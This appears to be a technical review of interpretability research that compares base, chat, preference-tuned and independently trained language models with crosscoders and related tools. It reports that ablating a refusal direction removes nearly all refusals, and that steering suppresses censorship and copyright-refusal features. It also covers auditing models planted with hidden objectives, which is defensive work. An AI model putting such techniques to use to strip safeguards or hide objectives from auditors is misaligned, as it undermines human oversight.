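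A feature that passes all four checks may still not be new to the fine-tune. When Kassem and colleagues steered the base model with the feature for false baking beliefs, it too began to endorse baking cakes at 450°F, which it had correctly rejected before. Its later layers could already respond to that direction, and fine-tuning may mainly have changed when the direction becomes active. The checks can show that the fine-tune uses a direction differently from the base model on certain kinds of text, and that this affects what the fine-tune writes.

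## What chat and preference tuning change inside a model

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chat model in several stages, together called post-training. Preference optimisation often comes between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the main test case for crosscoders above, also shows what this training adds. It is harder to establish whether any of what it adds is new to the model, as the steering result on baking beliefs suggested.

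### Chat-specific features in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues used their BatchTopK crosscoder to label 134 features as chat-only. Many of these features concern how an assistant should treat a message. The table shows how strongly four of them activate on contrasting prompts. Strengths are comparable only within a row.

| Feature | Strong response | Weak or no response |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" (75.8) | Harmless requests (0) |
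| Stereotypes | "I really don't like french people!" (47.9) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) |
| False information from the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48.0) | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
| Personal questions to the model | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) |

The base model presumably also encodes where the Eiffel Tower is. Chat training seems to add a signal that the user has got it wrong, which is more useful in an assistant than in a model that only continues text. Other chat-only features respond to jokes, requests for summaries or rewriting, the length of answer the user wants, missing information, and questions beyond the model's knowledge.

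Several features relate to refusal, each with its own triggers. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, steering with each of the first two features in the table made the model object to the question about making cheese. One objection was about safety and complexity, and the other was about harmful stereotypes. This fits the later finding of 11 geometrically distinct kinds of refusal. However, the prompts are illustrations and do not show how reliably each feature responds across thousands of requests.

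Minder and colleagues ran the patching test described earlier on 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the answers. Adding all the crosscoder's features to the base model's activations closed most of the gap between the two models' outputs. The test measures how much of the difference at the middle layer the features cover when the later layers, which turn the patched activation into words, come from the chat model. It does not show that the features would turn the base model into an assistant. The base model could not produce the patch by itself, because the crosscoder computes each feature's strength partly from the chat model's activations.

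### Template tokens, first words and late layers

In a chat model's input, template tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. About 40% of the chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B fire mainly on these tokens. To test how much the tokens matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on them and the base model's everywhere else. The remaining KL divergence was 0.507 over the second to tenth tokens of the answer and 0.239 over whole answers. These results were as good as, or slightly better than, those from adding the more chat-specific half of 3,176 features at every token.

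The few template tokens that open the model's turn can matter so much because they come after the user's message, so attention in the first half of the network can already have gathered information about the request at those positions. Minder and colleagues cite separate work in which refusal relied on information collected at template tokens. The concentration of chat tuning's effects on these tokens may also partly explain why it leaves only weak traces on unrelated text, which doesn't contain them.

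The two models differ most at the start of an answer. The average divergence over the second to tenth tokens was more than three times that over the full response. Later in an answer, the text already written makes the next token easier for either model to predict.

There is less evidence about which layers tuning changes. Minder and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly changed the upper layers and left lower-layer representations largely intact. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes an experiment that replaced the layers of base Gemma 2 2B with those of the chat model, a few at a time. With half the layers replaced, the model began to follow instructions but kept the base model's directness. When asked who had trained it, the hybrid at first named OpenAI and ChatGPT, and it correctly answered Google only once the replacement had passed layers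 20 to 25.

The researchers suggest that the chat layers established that the speaker was a chatbot, and the base layers then supplied the most famous chatbot in their training data. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment was informal, and layers from two models that never trained together may produce odd answers for other reasons.

Chat training also strengthens features that the base and chat models share. Activations were larger overall in the chat model, and its vectors for shared features were correspondingly a little longer. A list of chat-only features doesn't include this amplification.

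### Counting features after preference tuning

Preference tuning a finished chat model is a smaller change. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi et al., 2025) compared Google's chat model Gemma-2-9b-it with a version trained further with SimPO, a preference-optimisation method. On LMArena, which ranks models by human votes between pairs of answers, the SimPO version scored 20 points higher overall, or 15 after a correction for style.

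Boughorbel and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 features on layer 20 of the two models. They found no feature exclusive to either model, and most relative decoder norms lay between 0.3 and 0.6. They suggest that SimPO made only subtle changes to what instruction tuning had already built. But BatchTopK crosscoders also found no exclusive features for the medical and reasoning fine-tunes discussed above, so the method may be too insensitive to detect changes of this size.

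Comparing each model separately with the pretrained Gemma-2-9b then gave 113 features specific to the chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus described the texts that most activated each feature and sorted the descriptions into 30 categories within seven broad classes. The reported shifts are changes in each category's share of the features.

| Category | Chat model | SimPO version | Reported change in share |
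|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 features (16.07%) | 19 features (21.35%) | +32.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 (1.79%) | 4 (4.49%) | +151.7% |
| Model self-reference | 9 (8.04%) | 4 (4.49%) | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 (3.57%) | 1 (1.12%) | −68.5% |

The study published only the shares. They match whole numbers of features if the totals are 112 and 89, so the table uses those totals instead of the stated 113 and 92. The 32.8% rise in safety mechanisms then comes from one additional feature and a smaller total. If each feature were an independent draw, all four shifts would be about one standard error. Several shifts that large should appear by chance among 30 categories.

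The two sets of features also come from separately trained dictionaries. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* that features from such dictionaries do not correspond to one another. One dictionary might split a concept into three features where the other uses one, so the feature counts would differ even if the models did not. Shi and colleagues avoid this by training a single crosscoder jointly on the base model and two fine-tunes of it.

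Even a reliable count of features in each category would be weak evidence about behaviour, because a single strong feature can matter more than five weak ones. A category also describes only the texts on which a feature fires, so a feature that fires on sexual requests could lead to either refusal or compliance. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish what causes differences in performance.

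The human votes provide a partial check on these feature changes. Multilingual features became more common, and the SimPO version's scores rose in Chinese, German and Russian. Instruction-following features had one of the largest reported increases, but the instruction-following score rose by only 12 points, less than the overall score. Code-generation features fell from seven to four, while the coding score rose by 19 points, or 6 after the style correction. The same analysis of a version tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), another preference method, found a 9% fall in the share of safety features, corresponding to a change from 18 to 16.

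The percentages can help a reviewer choose what to test, but they do not show that SimPO made the model safer or more prone to hallucination. For example, a reviewer who saw three hallucination-detection features disappear could measure how often each model invents facts.

### The case that fine-tuning redirects

Many researchers suspect that fine-tuning mostly redirects existing mechanisms and rarely creates new ones. They argue that it involves little training, changes the weights only slightly, and often produces behaviours that the base model already shows less frequently. Their strongest evidence is that, where researchers have located a mechanism, the same components implement it before and after fine-tuning. The other evidence is weaker because a small weight change could still build a small new mechanism, and a rare behaviour could become common through a new mechanism.

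*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites two early studies in support. Prakash and colleagues studied how a model keeps track of entities in a text, and concluded that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism. In the other study, fine-tuned models learned simple wrappers around capabilities they already had.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested the same idea for facts and truthfulness in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For pairs of true and false statements, they copied activations from the model's processing of the true statement into its processing of the false one. Wherever this pushed the answer towards "true", the activation carried relevant knowledge. Maps of where this happened in Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version correlated at 0.98 or higher on every dataset.

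The direction for truthfulness also persisted after post-training. A classifier built from the base model's direction correctly classified 95.9% of statements about cities when applied to the chat model's activations, compared with 94.7% for the chat model's own direction. Steering with the two directions also gave similar results. But when Du and colleagues copied activations encoding factual knowledge between the models, those from the base model nearly always worked in the chat model, while the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training kept the old representations of facts and also developed new ones.

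Refusal fits the thesis less well. Du and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues showing that pretrained models already refuse some harmful requests, and that a chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model. In their own tests, Du and colleagues found that base Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests, so its later layers could already produce refusals.

The base model's refusal direction transferred poorly to the chat model. The chat model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's cut it only to 95%. Adding the base model's direction made the chat model refuse only 8% of harmless requests, while adding its own made it refuse all of them. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changed the refusal direction.

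Alternatively, the two directions may measure different things. Du and colleagues computed both by subtracting average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. In a base model that answers most harmful prompts, that difference may mainly represent the subject of the request. Still, the base direction made another model, trained from the same base with only supervised fine-tuning, refuse 85% of harmless requests.

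A mechanism has an input side, which determines what sets it off, and an output side, which determines what it does. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, separated the two in the weights. Let $W$ be a weight matrix before safety training and $W + \Delta W$ the same matrix afterwards. A singular value decomposition writes the change as a sum of simple parts, so that its effect on an incoming vector $a$ is

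$$\Delta W\, a = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (v_i \cdot a)\, u_i.$$

Each $v_i$ determines which inputs the change responds to, each $u_i$ is the direction it adds to the output, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. In small transformers trained on artificial data, harmless inputs hardly activated any $v_i$, while harmful ones activated a few of them strongly. Safety training had made a small change that mainly affected harmful inputs. This agrees with the redirection thesis, but the $u_i$ were nearly orthogonal to everything $W$ could already output, so by this measure the output directions were new.

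Jain and colleagues also multiplied $\Delta W$ by different amounts. Larger multiples separated harmful from harmless inputs more sharply. Scaling $\Delta W$ beyond its trained size made a weakly trained model more resistant to jailbreaks, and the model still performed well on harmless inputs. Tests on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B gave similar results. However, these tests compared pretrained models with chat models, so they could not isolate the effect of safety training from the rest of post-training.

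### Modelling the change in computation

Crosscoders compare the activations of two models, which are the results of their computation. Hu and colleagues model the change in the computation itself. In each layer, they keep the base model's MLP, the small network that works on each token separately, and train a sparse network $T$, called a transcoder adapter, to supply what fine-tuning changed:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{ft}}(x), \qquad T(x) = \sum_j \text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + b_j)\, d_j + c.$$

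Each feature $j$ fires when its input matches $e_j$ and adds $d_j$ to the output. Everything outside the MLPs, including attention, comes from the fine-tune. Training makes the combined model match the fine-tune's predictions and its activations at every layer, and a penalty keeps most features off. Training also passes activations from one model to the other partway through, which discourages later layers from correcting the errors of earlier ones.

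Hu and colleagues applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model made from it by training on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The adapter has 8,192 features in each of 28 layers. The base model's top prediction for the next token differed from the reasoning model's on 39.2% of tokens. Combining the base model's MLPs with the reasoning model's attention and other weights reduced the difference to 28.5%, and adding the adapter reduced it to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features could be active. The adapted models produced answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of its gains in accuracy.

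A language model classified only 8.6% of a sample of adapter features as directly related to reasoning. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, and 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. This suggests that much of the training went into domain knowledge, although the number of features in a class is only a rough guide to the class's importance.

Reasoning models often write "wait" and reconsider. Hu and colleagues traced this to 4,812 features that promote words such as "wait" or "hmm", and 811 that activate at fixed positions in the chat template. Removing both groups cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and more than halved answer length. Accuracy did not change on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. Adding both groups to the model with the base model's MLPs raised the frequency from nearly zero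 to 8.2 per thousand tokens, while adding either group alone had much less effect.

When Hu and colleagues traced one "wait" backwards, they found no meaningful contribution from the answer the model had just proposed, and no feature that checked the answer or represented doubt. The features that promote "wait" drew mainly on the base model's representations and on the template features. So the fine-tune had learned new computation that used existing representations. A crosscoder trained on activations might miss this, because it shows that a feature is active but not how the model computed it.

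The adapter still cannot show whether a representation is new. Hu and colleagues note that the texts that most strongly activate a feature show when new computation occurs, but the base model may already have represented what those texts have in common. The method also leaves changes to attention unexplained, and they tested it on only one pair of models. The fine-tuned model in that pair was trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger model, so the results may not apply to chat tuning or to reasoning learned through reinforcement learning.

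### Evidence for new mechanisms

The best evidence that post-training can create a mechanism is that chat models can sometimes detect concepts injected into their activations. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a direction for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The base version of Gemma 3 27B said yes about 40% of the time with an injection and 42% without one, so its answers did not indicate whether a concept had been injected. The chat version said yes about 39% of the time with an injection and never without one.

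In the chat version, the researchers found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gate features to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The main gate feature responded much more weakly to injections in the base model, which suggests that post-training developed the mechanism. But it still responded, so the base model may already have contained parts of the circuit.

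The public checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B show when the ability appears. After supervised fine-tuning, the model reported an injection more often when there was none. After DPO, its detection rate exceeded its false positive rate by 9.8 percentage points. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

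where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the model as it was before this stage, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Removing the reference model from this formula preserved the ability. Training only on the preferred answers did not produce it, so the contrast between good and bad answers seems to be what matters. The preference data did not need to come from any particular subject area.

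Post-training also suppresses the ability to detect injections. At a lower injection strength, removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that training models to deny having thoughts or internal states makes them deny injections as well.

Other abilities change at other stages. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2 7B recalled information from the prompt at each stage of the same sequence. Failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 at supervised fine-tuning, then only to 49 and 48 at the next two stages. The accuracy of a probe, a small classifier that reads the information from the activations, also rose at supervised fine-tuning, from 0.787 to 0.953, and then levelled off. These results do not show which stage formed the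 representation. In a related OLMo 3 model, 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code reduced recall from 0.590 to 0.510, with no detectable trend in what a probe could read. That model may have kept the information but used it less well.

The training method matters even when the data are the same. Shi and colleagues trained 4- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on one mathematics dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. They report that supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning changed the base model's representations less. On a test of common-sense questions, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 77.6%, the version trained with supervised fine-tuning 30.1% and the version trained with reinforcement learning 76.1%.

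Their crosscoder used an L1 penalty, which often causes features to be falsely labelled as specific to one model, so the number of new features is uncertain, but the intervention results don't depend on that number. Disabling a small set of features made the reinforcement-learning models worse across different tasks, and amplifying the same features improved the base models. This is evidence that reinforcement learning redirects features the base models could already use.

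If post-training only redirected existing features, a dictionary trained on the base model alone should be enough to describe the change. Kissane and colleagues found that such dictionaries can usually reconstruct a chat model's activations, according to Du and colleagues. But when *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* used one to look for changes in Gemma 2 2B, the features it identified were not interpretable. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including interference from template tokens and a dictionary that was too small, so this is weak evidence for new features. The result is better taken as a reason for reviewers to train a dictionary on the fine-tuned model, or on the difference between the models, before they conclude that nothing new has appeared.

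## Comparing models with different architectures

A fine-tune starts from its base model's weights, so both models produce activations of the same length, for the same tokens, and mostly along the same directions. None of this holds for models from different developers, and a developer's own next model may also have a new architecture. A 2024 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, suggested using crosscoders to compare such pairs. But published work applied them only to base models and their fine-tunes until February 2026, when Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models with no common parent.

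### Matching activations across models

Activations in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B have 2,880 numbers and those in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B have 4,096, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096, but subtraction would still be meaningless because the same direction may represent different things in each model. A crosscoder can handle both pairs because it learns a separate direction for each feature in each model, and the models share only the feature's strength.

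The crosscoder still needs pairs of activations that belong to the same piece of text, but the models may split text differently. One tokenizer might keep "1989" whole where another produces "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken's alignment algorithm compares the next token from each model. If the two don't match, it extends whichever piece of text is shorter until they do. It then keeps only the activation at the last token of each piece, on the assumption that attention has gathered the whole piece's meaning there. If it finds no match, it drops the rest of the text. In a trial, it aligned more than 99% of 1,000 texts for both pairs of models. Most failures were chats with curly quotation marks, emoji or other special characters.

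They collected 100 million matched pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chat. They rescaled the activations so that both models counted about equally, and ignored any vector more than twice the median length. Qwen's activations at the first token can be ten times the median length and would otherwise have dominated training.

### A dictionary in three parts

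To counter the standard crosscoder's bias towards shared features, Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary before training. One set of features, $I_A$, belongs to model A, another, $I_B$, belongs to model B, and both models use the remaining set, $I_S$. The loss is

$$L = \Big\| h^A - \sum_{j \in I_A \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^A \Big\|^2 + \Big\| h^B - \sum_{j \in I_B \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^B \Big\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}.$$

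A feature in $I_A$ appears only in the first term, so errors in reconstructing model B cannot turn it into a shared feature. The auxiliary term $L_{\text{aux}}$ revives dead features by training them on whatever the active features fail to reconstruct. BatchTopK allows an average of 200 active features per token. In the main runs, the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared.

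A DFC fixes the relative decoder norm at 0 or 1 for every reserved feature, whatever the other model contains. The "exclusive" label is therefore not based on a measurement, whereas in a standard crosscoder it is based on an unreliable one. The researchers also choose the number of exclusive features in advance. If two models differed in only 300 concepts, the other 6,250 or so features reserved for each model would still be used, because training favours any use that reduces the loss. BatchTopK discourages representing a common concept twice, but if the shared part is too small for everything the models have in common, some common concepts will probably end up in the reserved parts.

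Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial activations with known contents. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space, and gave each of two imaginary models 51 concepts that the other lacked. To imitate separate training, they passed the second model's concepts through a random linear map and added a constant shift. They counted a feature as recovering a concept if the cosine similarity between the two exceeded 0.8.

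The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, the remedy Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably the case in real models. All three learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the DFC.

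The DFC also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts it had marked as exclusive, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off for safety audits, where they consider a missed difference worse than a spurious one that later tests can remove. However, the artificial models suit the method unusually well, because every concept in them is either fully shared or fully exclusive, and one linear map translates all the shared ones. Real models can represent the same concept at different strengths, or use it on different texts.

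### Two checks on real models

If the shared part of the dictionary matched concepts wrongly, the exclusive parts would mean little. To check it, Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions for three personas in Llama (evil, hallucinating and sycophantic), which they had found without the crosscoder, and translated them into Qwen's activation space. For a Llama direction $v^A$, they selected the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged those features' Qwen directions:

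$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos\big(d_i^A, v^A\big).$$

They then rescaled $v^B$ to the length of $v^A$. No single feature in the dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three directions, so the translation had to combine several features. The translation worked for all three personas. With the hallucinating direction, for example, both models invented Nobel Prize winners. The evidence is sample answers rather than scores, but it suggests that the shared features correspond reasonably well. It does not show that the features in the exclusive parts belong there.

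For those, Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and translated each feature's direction with it:

$$d' = Wd + b.$$

Next, they steered the first model with $d$ and the second with $d'$ at ten strengths on open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a feature whose effect does not transfer at all scores 5.

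In one comparison, 500 features of each type were sampled from a DFC and a standard crosscoder, both trained on Llama and Qwen, and those that were dead, uninterpretable or had no clear steering effect were discarded. The DFC's exclusive features scored 5 more often, while many of the standard crosscoder's most exclusive features scored 1. Shared features had nearly the same scores in both crosscoders.

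The DFC therefore seems better at finding features that this linear map cannot transfer. But a transfer can fail either because the second model has no counterpart or because the map is poor, and the score does not distinguish these causes. One published example, which scored 5, is a Llama feature for floating islands, a subject Qwen surely also represents. Steering with this feature made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". A translated feature for legal time limits had much the same effect on Qwen, but it scored 1 because both models also kept using the word "problem". This suggests that translated vectors disrupt Qwen in a similar way whatever their content.

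The constant $b$ might be part of the reason. A direction is a difference between two activations, so the constant cancels: $(Wh_1 + b) - (Wh_2 + b) = W(h_1 - h_2)$. If the experiments used the published formula, they added the same extra vector to every translated feature.

### Llama against Qwen

The comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B produced the best-known result, a Qwen-exclusive feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. By default, Qwen refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. When Jiralerspong and Bricken suppressed the feature, the model described the protests and the crackdown, and when they amplified it, the model defended the government. They repeated the test on 30 prompts about politically sensitive subjects in China and had Claude rate the answers. The answers stayed coherent, and their alignment with the government's position rose and fell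 with the steering strength. Steering Llama with the direction translated from Qwen had almost no effect.

The name "party alignment" describes the effect of steering the feature. Based on the texts that activate it most strongly, Claude labelled the feature as terms related to human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists and religious groups in China. The feature may therefore detect a sensitive subject, and Qwen's later layers may then produce a refusal or the official position. This would explain why suppressing the feature makes the model more forthcoming.

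Llama's exclusive features included one for American exceptionalism. On 30 prompts about the United States, amplifying it moved Llama from balanced answers to claims of American superiority, while applying the translated direction to Qwen left its answers at the lowest rating. Suppressing the feature had no notable effect, so it is weaker evidence of a behavioural difference than the party-alignment feature, whose suppression changes what Qwen normally says. The amplification result shows only that Llama can be pushed towards a view it did not express in its default answers.

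To check that the features were specific to one country, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered with them on questions about other countries. Llama then talked about the United States when asked to describe China, Italy or India. However, these examples used four to ten times the feature's highest natural strength, and steering that strongly might turn any answer towards the feature's subject.

The DFC also found Qwen features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and China's lending to developing countries. Amplifying any of them made Qwen produce pro-government statements when asked what was on its mind. The standard crosscoder found only one broad feature for authoritarian governments. It ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so a reviewer working down the list from the top could easily have stopped before reaching it.

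### GPT-OSS against DeepSeek

The second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls copyright refusals. Normally, GPT-OSS declines to reproduce song lyrics or passages from novels, while the DeepSeek model tries to. With the feature suppressed, GPT-OSS tried too, but it became less coherent and mostly invented the text, so removing the refusal did not give access to accurate copies. With the feature amplified, GPT-OSS refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. In a milder case, its written reasoning included a check on whether an explanation of photosynthesis might be copyrighted, but it then answered normally.

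GPT-OSS also had a feature for its identity as ChatGPT. Amplifying it made the model reliably mention ChatGPT, but only at strengths that had already damaged its answers. In the DeepSeek model, the DFC found a party-alignment feature that worked much like Qwen's. All three features had an exclusivity score of 5.

Jiralerspong and Bricken present the second party-alignment feature as a replication in a separate model. But DeepSeek made this model by further training a Qwen3-8B base model, so the feature may well come from Qwen. The result shows that the method can find a similar feature when the reference model is different, but it is weaker evidence about Chinese models in general.

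The researchers expected to find ideological features because earlier work had shown a DeepSeek model refusing questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. A ChatGPT identity feature in an OpenAI model is also unsurprising. But they had not known that the models differed in copyright refusals, so the copyright feature is the main evidence that the method can reveal a difference nobody was looking for.

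### Exclusive representations and exclusive concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken state explicitly that "exclusive" refers to a representation. They claim that Qwen has a direction for party alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama's activations. This does not imply that Llama lacks information about the party's positions, and it could presumably write a speech for a party official.

A concept can be present in both models and still look exclusive to one. The second model might spread it over several features, or represent it at another layer, which the comparison would miss because it covers only one layer per model. A linear map trained to minimise average error may also translate rare concepts badly, because they contribute little to the average. Training a probe on Llama's activations to predict where Qwen's feature fires would be a more direct test. The probe would probably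 succeed for a feature that fires on text about Chinese dissidents, which would suggest that Llama has the information too but responds to it differently.

Most exclusive features have no obvious connection to a behavioural difference. The table shows the number of features in each model's reserved part of the dictionary, which had room for about 6,550. A feature counts as interpretable if Claude could use the feature's description to tell activating texts from random ones with at least 80% accuracy. Claude also flagged features whose descriptions suggested harmful or otherwise concerning content.

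| Model | Active | Active and interpretable | Flagged | Highlighted for clear steering effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |

The eight highlighted features came from more than 20,000 interpretable ones. Nobody examined most of the others, so they may not all be false. But a random sample of features with an exclusivity score of 5 is not encouraging. Llama's included features about hiking trails, severe winter weather and travel advice, and Qwen's included features about leap years, building materials and marriage customs.

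Llama and Qwen both had flagged "exclusive" features for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules, so these concepts were not exclusive to either model. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that the two models refused similarly when prompted with such content. They suggest that the models may reach the same behaviour through different mechanisms, or that the crosscoder may have failed to align the features. They found no such duplicates among the ideological features, since no Llama-exclusive feature promoted the Chinese government's positions and no Qwen-exclusive feature promoted American exceptionalism.

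A control could show how many of these features would appear without any real difference. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, trains a second, "null" crosscoder to measure how many apparently specific features arise when there is no systematic difference, and requires the real crosscoder to produce at least twice as many. Comparing the number of exclusive features would not work for a DFC, because its designers fix that number. But researchers could train a DFC on two models that differ only in their random starting weights and see how many features still get an exclusivity score of 5.

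### How often the features reappear

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in their random seed. The other two reserved 3% and 1%.

| Feature | 5% reserved, three seeds | 3% reserved | 1% reserved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment (Qwen) | 3 of 3 | Yes | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 2 of 3 | Yes | Yes | 4 of 5 |
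| Chinese lending (Qwen) | 2 of 3 | Yes | No | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | 2 of 3 | No | No | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | 2 of 3 | No | No | 2 of 5 |

Five other features each appeared in only one run, including Qwen features for Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19, and a Llama feature for Native American history.

These counts depend on which features are treated as the same. The descriptions behind the five party-alignment findings range from Chinese dissidents to communist governments in general, so the match is looser than "5 of 5" suggests. A feature that seems to be missing may also have merged with a broader one. The third 5% run has no separate Taiwan feature, but its party-alignment feature covers Taiwan's status along with Tibet and Tiananmen Square.

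Because a feature may appear in only some training runs, an auditor can improve the chance of finding it by training several crosscoders. If a feature appears in 40% of runs, three independent runs have a 78% chance of finding it ($1 - 0.6^3$). For a feature that appears in 20% of runs, the chance is 49%. Collecting activations took a day on three high-end GPUs, and each crosscoder then took about a day to train on one GPU. Labelling the features required about 500,000 queries to Claude per experiment.

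Because of these problems, Jiralerspong and Bricken propose using the method as a high-recall first screen, one that should miss few real differences, followed by steering and other tests. In Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), they call it "not a silver bullet" and say they have not yet applied it to frontier models. The method also does not show whether a developer trained a behaviour deliberately or the model picked it up from its data.

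A first screen can tolerate many false positives, so the thousands of mundane features mainly add work. Missed differences are more serious. The evidence for high recall comes from artificial data, because nobody has a complete list of the real differences between Llama and Qwen. The variation between seeds suggests that recall is good for broad differences and much worse for narrow ones. Recall also depends on the filter that reduces thousands of features to a few hundred. Claude labelled the ChatGPT identity feature as references to OpenAI as a non-profit organisation, and a reviewer could easily skip that description.

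DFCs also do not replace crosscoders designed for fine-tunes. In preliminary tests on base models and their fine-tunes, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", near-duplicate features that appeared in both models' exclusive sets. Kassem and colleagues likewise describe DFCs as suited to large, stable differences between independently trained models.

### Other models and larger reference groups

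*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, March 2026) compares an ordinary transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its specialised sub-networks. Both models were tiny, with five layers, and the researchers trained them from scratch on about a billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories written in a children's style. Their best crosscoder labelled 3,226 features as exclusive to the ordinary model, 910 as exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model and 18,940 as shared. The features' scores did not form the three separate clusters seen in comparisons of base and chat models.

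They classed a feature as exclusive if its relative decoder norm was above 0.7 or below 0.3, which allows the weaker direction to be up to 60% as long as the stronger one. Many of the features they classed as exclusive may therefore exist in both models. They also concluded that a standard crosscoder overestimates what the models share, because many of its shared features pointed in nearly unrelated directions in the two models. But in separately trained models, even a perfectly shared concept would be expected to have nearly unrelated directions. Their remedy forces designated features to point the same way in both models, which assumes a common set of directions that separate training does not provide. They did not examine what the features mean, so the study shows that crosscoders can run on such pairs but gives little reason to trust the counts of exclusive and shared features.

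A more useful follow-up replaces the single reference model with a group. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train a shared dictionary on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To examine a fifth model, they keep the dictionary's feature strengths $z$ fixed and fit only a linear decoder $D$ that predicts the new model's activations from them. The remainder,

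$$r = h - Dz,$$

is whatever the four reference models' features do not explain, and a separate sparse autoencoder looks for features in it. This means that reviewers can reuse the labels of the shared features each time a new model appears.

Wu and Che tested this on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B after planting odd objectives in them, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. In all six runs, the planted feature best separated answers showing the objective from ordinary answers. On Mistral, the first relevant feature ranked 9th in a crosscoder trained on a pair of models and 12th in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Steering against the top six directions removed the planted behaviour completely, but could also make answers generic. The ranking required answers that displayed the objective, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective would not have.

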